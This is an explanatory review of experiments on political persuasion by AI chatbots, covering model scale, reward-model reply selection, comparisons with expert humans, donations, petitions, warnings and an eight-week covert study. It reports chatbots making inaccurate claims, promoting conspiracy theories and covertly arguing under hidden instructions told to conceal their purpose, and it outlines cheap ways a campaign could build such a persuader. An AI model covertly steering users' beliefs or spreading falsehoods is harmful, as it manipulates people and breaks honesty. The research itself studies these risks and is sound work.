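Researchers can vary a language model's size, training and instructions separately to see which of them affect its persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three survey experiments that did this. They included 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once, for 76,977 participations in total. Each person discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

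Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. A single 200-word message from the model GPT-4o raised average agreement by 6.1 points relative to a control group, and a conversation with the model raised it by 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The table shows how much each change added to the effect of a conversation.

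| Change | Effect before (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

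The first row is a projection from the trend across 17 models, with size measured by the computation used in initial training. The trend was clear among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, but unreliable among commercial models, which their developers had post-trained in different ways. By this trend, a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points, less than the gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training.

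However, the GPT-4o comparison doesn't separate persuasion from general ability, because OpenAI's later post-training may have made the model better at many things, including persuasion. Training aimed only at persuasion is a cleaner test.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways to make models more persuasive. One was to train open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The other used a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's view would change. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

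This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), from about 6 points to about 9. That made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far larger. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg concluded that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

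However, the small model didn't do this alone. Llama wrote the replies, and a version of GPT-4o chose among them at every turn. Training the open models by imitation had achieved almost nothing. A group that wanted to run everything on its own computers would also need a small reward model to choose the replies, which the experiments didn't test. If it used GPT-4o instead, it would depend on OpenAI's service, and the company might notice.

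Still, persuasion training is cheap by the standards of AI development. If each of the 56,283 conversations took the average nine minutes, participants spent about 8,400 hours on them. Paying them an assumed £10 an hour would cost about £84,000, which many political parties could afford.

Changing the model's instructions took even fewer resources. The researchers compared eight instructions, and the most effective was to supply facts and evidence. Telling the model to listen at length before arguing, or to appeal to the other person's moral values, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could, although political scientists recommend both techniques to human campaigners. Personalisation, which gave the model details such as a person's starting opinion, age and party, never added more than one point.

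The more persuasive settings also tended to make the models less accurate. Another AI model checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them as accurate. It rated 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when that model was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

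### How much size matters for a single message

A model that writes only one message seems to need even less general ability. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 participants. None of the models had training in persuasion.

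The 2024 preprint of this study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, reports that a message from a model of average size moved people by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. The effect rose by 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count, so each doubling of a model's size added about 0.9 points (1.26 × ln 2). Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters would therefore add as much as going from 150 to 300 billion, at a small fraction of the cost. Messages from some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as those from the leading commercial models of the time and those written by human researchers.

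The researchers then looked for what the larger models did better. They scored messages for length, readability, and moral and emotional language, but none of these reliably predicted persuasion. The only feature that did was whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The leading models already had perfect scores on this measure, and once the researchers adjusted for it, model size no longer had a significant effect on persuasion.

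The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. But it suggests that general ability matters until a model can write a sensible argument on request, and matters much less after that. Conversation probably requires more general ability, because the model must also understand and answer objections.

### Whether the most capable models persuade best

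If persuasive skill closely followed general ability, models should rank similarly on both. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The models argued about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and about in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The results below are percentage-point changes in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so they can't be compared directly with the average-agreement figures above.

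The first experiment, in August 2025, also tested a real campaign advertisement. On tuition, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, a technical fault stopped the video from playing, so the researchers took its effect from their 2025 study and adjusted for differences between the participants. The chatbots raised support by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the advertisement. Without the adjustment, the advertisement's effect was 9.7 points, still smaller than the chatbots' effect.

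These comparisons favour the chatbot in one respect, because it had far more of a person's attention than a short video did. The typical conversation ran to seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote about 600 words. The experiment compares the two methods on willing participants, but it doesn't show which would persuade voters more per minute of their time.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order was the same on both issues. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, the gap between Claude and Grok was well outside the margin of error, but Claude's lead over GPT-5 was not.

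General ability doesn't obviously explain this order. Grok 4 came last, although its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge and reasoning. That was about double the score of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier. Gemini 3 finished third, although analysts credited it with an unusually large jump in general performance. The most persuasive model isn't simply the one with the best test scores, but four models are too few to establish or rule out a correlation.

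Comparing the same model under different instructions gives stronger evidence. GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people and ranked first when simply told to persuade, but moved 11.0% and ranked last when told to rely on information. That second instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive. GPT-5 had the same general ability in both cases, so the difference came from how it used that ability.

Chen and colleagues suggest that calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their state representative, may explain GPT-5's success with the plain instruction. Conversations with more calls to action had larger effects. But a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call once someone has started to agree, so the calls to action could be a result of the persuasion.

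The most effective instruction in the *Science* study, to use facts and evidence, gave no overall advantage with these newer models. A method that makes one model more persuasive may fail with the next, so a campaign would have to keep testing its methods.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the policies than when they argued against them. Supporting the policy was the more left-wing position on both issues. Claude moved 26.2% of people towards support and 11.8% towards opposition, while Grok moved 16.9% and 7.9%. This doesn't show that the models are better at left-wing arguments, because those arguments went to people who had started out opposed to the policies, while the right-wing arguments went to people who had started out in favour, and one group may have been easier to persuade. The gap could also have come from how participants were recruited or from the choice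 of only two issues.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability are making models substantially more persuasive. Their best evidence is the contrast with their 2025 study, in which an older Claude model was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Broad progress may well have helped, but the newer models also had different post-training. In GPT-4o, a change in post-training was enough to alter persuasiveness substantially while the model's size stayed the same.

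### Narrow in use and narrow in ability

Whether these chatbots count as narrow depends on whether the word describes their use or their ability. A system is narrow in use if it has only been given one job, whatever else it could do, and narrow in ability if it can't do much else. Project Debater was narrow in ability, and CICERO mostly was too, although its dialogue model was first trained on general internet text. Neither persuaded people as well as skilled humans did.

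The more persuasive version of Llama was narrow only in how it was used. The reward model affected which reply a person saw but did not change Llama itself, which could still have translated a letter or written a computer program. The reward model was the part of the system closest to a specialised persuader, since it was used only to predict which replies would change someone's mind. It resembles the analyser on Kokotajlo's list of persuasion tools, but it too began as a general-purpose model.

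Persuasion seems to draw on broad training. Llama 3.1 8B had learned from 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) before anyone taught it to argue about politics. This made it fluent and gave it at least some knowledge of hundreds of political issues. Project Debater, by contrast, had to search newspaper articles for facts and often couldn't tell which ones were relevant.

A single-issue campaign might need a much narrower model. It could give a small model a list of facts and train it on common objections. To find out how narrow a persuasive model can be, researchers could train one mainly on political conversation, or remove unrelated abilities such as programming from an existing model, and see whether it was less persuasive as a result. None of the experiments cited here did this.

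The first premise is therefore well supported if "without general ability" means without general intelligence. Llama 3.1 8B falls far short of an adult on most cognitive tasks, but with help from the reward model it could change people's views in a nine-minute conversation. If the phrase means without broad training, the premise has little support so far.

The difference may hardly matter to a campaign, because anyone can download a broadly trained model and use it for a narrow task. It matters more for the premise about timing. If the best persuaders continue to come from the most general models, general AI may arrive soon after the first superhuman persuader.

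## What controlled experiments show about attitudes, votes and donations

The experiments on model size and training measured opinions about policies. In an election, people choose between candidates, whom they may already know well and strongly like or dislike. Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change those preferences too, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025).

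### Conversations about real elections

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100 and explain it in writing. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. The chatbot received the person's explanation and instructions to be polite and stick to facts. The conversation took about six minutes (Smithsonian magazine, *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

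The chatbots had little effect on people who already supported the candidate being promoted and more on people who didn't. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author of the study, gave these figures in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The researchers repeated the experiment shortly before national elections in Canada and Poland, where the effects were about three times as large.

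| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Candidates | Harris, Trump | Carney, Poilievre | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki |
| Average shift among opponents (points out of 100) | 3.9 to Harris, 2.3 to Trump | About 10 | About 10 |
| People who switched their stated vote | About 1 in 25 | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |

The last row comes from David Rand, a senior author, who cautioned in AFP's *Studies* (2025) that voting intentions aren't the same as votes. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who didn't take part in the research, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that so few Americans switched because the chatbot made people feel warmer towards the other candidate but didn't make them think less of their own.

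Even so, Science in Poland reports that the American effect was about four times that of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Its value to a campaign depends on how many people the chatbot reaches. If a campaign held such conversations with 5% of voters, all of them supporters of its opponent, and 1 in 25 switched, 0.2% of the electorate would change sides. The margin would move by 0.4 percentage points, which could decide a very close race.

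The chatbots seem to have moved people more where opinions were less settled. In a smaller experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts, opinions on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics shifted by 10 to 14 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. This fits Zaller's account, in which people who ignore politics receive few political messages but readily accept those that reach them. Their lack of exposure normally protects them from persuasion, but the experiment removed that protection by assigning everybody a conversation.

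When the researchers stopped the chatbot from citing facts and data, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate. In all three countries, however, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though they too were told to be truthful. Rand thinks the models probably reproduced a pattern in their training data, since several studies have found that right-leaning content on the internet is less accurate.

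### AI against expert persuaders

A chatbot could persuade voters better than an advertisement does but worse than a skilled person given the same few minutes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled people in four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting any data). Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations with a human or an AI, without being told which.

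In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a conversation with an AI, answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading general-purpose models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, with instructions to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

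The researchers sought good human opponents and made them try hard. They started with ordinary people recruited online. To find talented amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four former world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals they expected to argue best. Finally, the researchers hired canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

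| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 bonus per conversation, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, 7 days' notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
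| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about £10 bonus per conversation, 8 more hours of preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Effects in the table are changes in average agreement relative to the control group. The bonus for each conversation was larger the more persuasive the person was compared with the AI. The best performers in every group except the first also competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

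Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who was clearly more persuasive than the AI. When they estimated each person's effect separately, the largest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. That method pulls extreme results towards the group average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without the adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were nominally better than the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

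People have improved at board games by studying the machines that beat them, so the researchers tested whether 43 of the debaters could learn from the AI in the same way. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw how much each of their own earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

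The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and message length. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. With the limits in place, the difference between them was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

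The AI probably didn't argue much better per word than a coached champion. Its advantage was that it could say more, and the rules of the experiment may have increased that advantage. Human persuaders couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, whereas a real campaign could give its volunteers a library of prepared answers. The AI might also lose its lead where long messages are unwelcome, such as in text messages. A campaign might still prefer it there, because one system can hold thousands of conversations at once.

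### Why saying more persuades more

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, whether true or false. A persuader who writes faster can make more claims before the other person has to leave. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling, whether from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40, went with roughly the same gain. The difference in persuasiveness between humans and the full-speed AI was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of claims.

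Participants' ratings support the same account. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the AI understood them fell by only about half as much.

It isn't clear from the data why more claims should help. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

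Claim density doesn't explain everything either. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Each human claim seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because the debaters chose theirs better. The researchers also varied speed and length together and never varied the number of claims alone, so the experiment proves that output matters but not that claims are the reason. In Lin and colleagues' experiments in Canada and Poland, removing the facts greatly reduced the effect, which suggests that claims do contribute.

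If claim density explains most of the persuasive effect, a narrow persuader is more plausible. Supplying many relevant claims quickly is a narrower skill than understanding people deeply, and a system might do it by drawing on a prepared list of facts. Project Debater worked in much this way, but it often chose facts that missed the point. The system would need enough understanding to pick claims that answer what the other person has just written.

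### Whether the claims have to be true

Participants in the expert-human experiments were poor at telling true claims from false ones. They were about as likely to feel that a persuader had lied whether a small or large share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate. They said they had learned "a lot" as often with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, and both kinds of claim had about the same association with persuasion.

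That evidence is correlational, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the question experimentally in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. In one experiment, with 814 people and the ordinary version of GPT-4o, average belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Nearly all of the theories were false, yet the chatbot was not clearly more persuasive when it argued against them.

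In the next experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief in the theories by about as much, 11.0 points, but when arguing for them it raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than before. This comparison is between two separately recruited groups, though the difference is large.

This result and the finding that accuracy hardly matters can both be true if listeners can't tell which claims are false, but few true claims support a false conclusion. Someone arguing for a false conclusion would then run out of evidence unless they could invent it. Conversations in both experiments averaged about 12 substantive, checkable claims, so the honest chatbot didn't simply say less. Its claims probably gave the theory weaker support. The number of claims therefore matters only if they support the persuader's conclusion.

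This gives whoever controls the model a good deal of influence over which side benefits. Costello and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. A second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, also reduced belief to below its starting level. But a campaign running its own model could leave out the instruction to be truthful, and would have no reason to offer a correction.

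### Donations and petitions

The fourth of the expert-human experiments involved real money, because people can change their opinion in a survey without giving anything up. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some had talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Relative to a control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

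The AI persuaded more people to donate and got larger gifts from those who did, so its advantage extends beyond changing opinions. However, a political donation would usually be much larger and would come from money the donor already had instead of a bonus received minutes earlier.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each person talked with an AI for about seven minutes, either about a real petition, on a subject such as electoral reform, facial recognition or child poverty, or about something neutral. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7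 in the second.

The researchers found no statistically significant correlation between how much a method changed support for the petition and how much it changed signing. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

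These correlations are calculated across eight strategies rather than across people. With so few data points, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

Other evidence from the same experiments is more convincing. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions, but in the second experiment it was the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the AI combine all the strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act, and leading them through a series of small commitments, also raised signing more than giving information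 did. How much people felt they had learned correlated closely with the change in their opinions but had no detectable relationship with signing.

Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference in politics between persuasion, which changes people's views, and mobilisation, which gets supporters to act.

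Election results depend on both persuasion and turnout, so a shift in opinion is a poor guide to a change in votes. As an invented example, suppose two chatbots each talk to 100 opponents and 100 supporters of a candidate. The first uses many facts and wins over ten opponents in a survey, but only three of them vote for the candidate, which changes the margin by six votes. The second wins over four opponents, one of whom votes for the candidate, but also gets eight supporters to vote who would have stayed at home, which changes the margin by ten votes. The second helps the candidate more, even though the first would do better in a survey. We can't tell from the experiments on opinions which case is closer to the truth.

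Unlike signing a petition, switching candidates takes no extra effort for someone who always votes, so a new preference might easily carry over to their vote. The lack of correlation therefore casts more doubt on predictions about turnout than on predictions about how regular voters choose. But a regular voter's new preference still has to last until election day and outweigh their party loyalty.

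### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers asked participants in the expert-human experiments the same questions again. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people replied, five to ten months (median ten) after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect on average agreement had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, about a seventh of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

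The AI kept a lead of 1.5 points over the humans, so its speed hadn't made the changes of mind unusually short-lived. The lasting effect also makes it less likely that people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for ten months. But the follow-up wasn't preregistered, and the true remaining effect could plausibly be between 0.4 and 3.3 points.

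The effect on donations seems to have been even less durable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1 and another chance to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their giving this time.

Shorter follow-ups suggest that most of the fading happens early. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect on Americans' candidate preferences remained after a month, slightly less than in the large British experiment on policy issues. If effects kept shrinking to 40% of their size every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, so the decline must slow down. Effects on feelings may fade faster than effects on policy opinions. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with an AI, but most of that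 warmth was gone within a week.

A campaign can partly offset the fast decay by holding its conversations in the final days before an election, though it would then compete with every other campaign for the same people's attention. Changing a country's politics for longer would mean repeating the conversations, and these experiments don't show whether a second or tenth conversation would add to the effect, only restore it, or annoy people.

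### Warnings and their cost

The argument that narrow AI could transform politics assumes that defences improve too slowly. One easy defence is to make people suspicious of the chatbot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held economic views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed not to invent evidence, tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation.

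Before the conversation, some Republicans read a warning that ChatGPT's training data skewed left, and some Democrats read that it skewed right. A stronger version added a true account of donations or remarks by Sam Altman that linked him to the other party, with a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without any warning, by 0.93 after the milder warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. A general warning that AI can be biased, with no mention of a party, made no significant difference.

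Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more to the chatbot than the control group did and argued with it more, as people might with a political opponent. This suggests that some of a chatbot's persuasive power comes from seeming neutral. Chatbots could lose that appearance as politicians accuse AI companies of taking sides, and a campaign's own chatbot couldn't easily claim to be neutral at all.

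Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do reduces its influence even more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which a prominent "AI-generated" label had practically no effect. The chatbot raised average agreement by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, presumably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. Showing people the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, cut the effect to 6.3 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a similar reduction, 48%, from a brief warning that AI models can be told to persuade and may present information selectively.

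These results are some of the best evidence against the premise about defences, because a rival party, a journalist or a regulator could give such warnings at little cost. But the warnings are an incomplete defence, since about half or more of the effect survived in every case, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. The law can require a campaign to disclose its instructions, but a campaign willing to deceive voters might also lie about its instructions.

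Warnings can also protect mistaken beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot gave people the mainstream view among economists, and the warning made them more likely to keep their misconceptions. This is a mild version of the problem Kokotajlo raised, that people who learn to distrust clever arguments will also resist good ones.

### What paid participants can and cannot show

Paying people to talk to a chatbot lets researchers assign conversations at random and keep nearly everyone to the end. In the expert-human experiments, between 3.5% and 5% of people who started a conversation left before answering the final questions. Random assignment and low dropout make the comparison between AI and human persuaders trustworthy for text conversations between strangers. The comparison doesn't extend to face-to-face conversation, where a canvasser's presence might matter more, or to conversations with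 a friend whom the listener already trusts.

Paid participants also give attention that a campaign can't count on. Six messages from the full-speed AI, at 294 words each, total nearly 1,800 words of argument about a policy the reader didn't choose. The AI's advantage over the debaters depended on people reading text like this. Someone who skimmed the first message and closed the window would have received few of the 37 claims. As Velez and colleagues observe, such designs measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place, but not how often one would take place.

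Outside these experiments, the results could differ in more than size. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, participants had to exchange two rounds of messages with a chatbot before they could move on, and those who knew its purpose stayed to argue with it. Outside a study they could have left at once, so a warning might protect people much better than it did in the experiment. Participants in most of these studies also heard only one side, whereas voters hear several.

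A chatbot's effect also depends on who chooses to talk to it. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiments changed opponents' preferences most, but opponents are probably the least likely to start a conversation with a rival candidate's chatbot. Supporters are more likely to start one, but their opinions can't shift much further in the candidate's favor. A campaign that relied on people to start the conversation might therefore be less persuasive than these experiments suggest, and its best use of a chatbot might be to get its supporters to sign petitions, donate and vote.

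## What happens when people use AI on their own terms

Most people who open a chatbot at home want help with an essay, a recipe or a spreadsheet, so anyone hoping to use it to change their politics would first have to bring politics into the conversation. In November 2026, Velez and colleagues published an eight-week experiment that tested how much of a chatbot's persuasive effect remains under those conditions.

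### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service that worked much like ChatGPT or Claude. It could search the web, read uploaded files and speak. It ran on two general-purpose models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences to it.

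For the first four weeks, participants earned small payments for doing tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. The tasks were meant to make the chatbot familiar, because people may trust an assistant they already use more than one they first encounter in a survey. Average trust rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. The other 1,738 kept the ordinary chatbot, and 632 of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

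Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot could bring up UBI only when a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. It then had to add a sentence or two for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. Velez and colleagues picked UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working. American politicians seldom discuss it, so few voters hold firm opinions on it, and it fits easily into conversations about work and money.

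| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in UBI index (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in share backing $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Both changes are towards whichever side the chatbot argued for. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect in any week and no sign that small exposures were adding up. Over eight weeks, a familiar assistant had about a tenth of the effect that an unfamiliar one had in a few minutes.

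### Why the covert arguments did so little

People in the covert group held 92,308 conversations, about 65 each. By the researchers' estimate, about 18 of each person's conversations gave the chatbot a chance to bring up UBI, and it did so in roughly one in nine of those. UBI therefore came up about twice per person in eight weeks.

Participants did not contribute equally to that average. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everybody to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news page and put suggested topics about money and the economy on the home page. Over the remaining three weeks, the share who had encountered the subject rose to 60%. At the earlier pace, reaching that level would have taken 11 weeks longer.

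Low exposure explains only part of the shortfall. Some mentions of UBI were too hedged to count as arguments. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did hear the chatbot argue its assigned side moved by 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

The arguments were also short. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about UBI, compared with 212 in the open one. But brevity can't be the whole explanation either, because two covert mentions came to about half the words of an open conversation, while the covert effect was only a tenth as large. The effect may also have faded. It was 0.099 SD among people who happened to have a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week. These people weren't chosen at random, but the pattern fits the rapid fading in laboratory studies.

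It is less clear whether a larger number of covert arguments would have changed opinions more. Velez and colleagues used the first four weeks to predict which participants would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, yet their opinions moved no further. This is only weak evidence that more arguments would not have helped, because the top third still averaged fewer than two such conversations and the bottom third fewer than one. If every conversation had the same small effect, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

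Secrecy probably wasn't the obstacle. During the first four weeks, the researchers had tested a different hidden instruction, which told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up. For this test, they paid participants to bring it up. Opinions moved by 0.17 SD compared with those of people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and close to zero after nine weeks. A hidden instruction can evidently shift opinions when people set out to discuss the topic, but they seldom do so in ordinary use.

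### How often people bring politics to a chatbot

The experiment ran in the months before the US midterm elections of November 2026, but by a keyword count only 0.74% of conversations on the platform concerned them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives similar figures for Claude, based on 250,000 conversations in one week of September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, broadly defined, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. In the spring, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data Anthropic released, politics was about as common a topic as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

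Political use looks more common in polls than in shares of conversations. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. In late September, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Both kinds of figure can be right, because someone who asks about the ballot in one conversation out of a hundred counts fully in the poll, though only 1% of their conversations are political.

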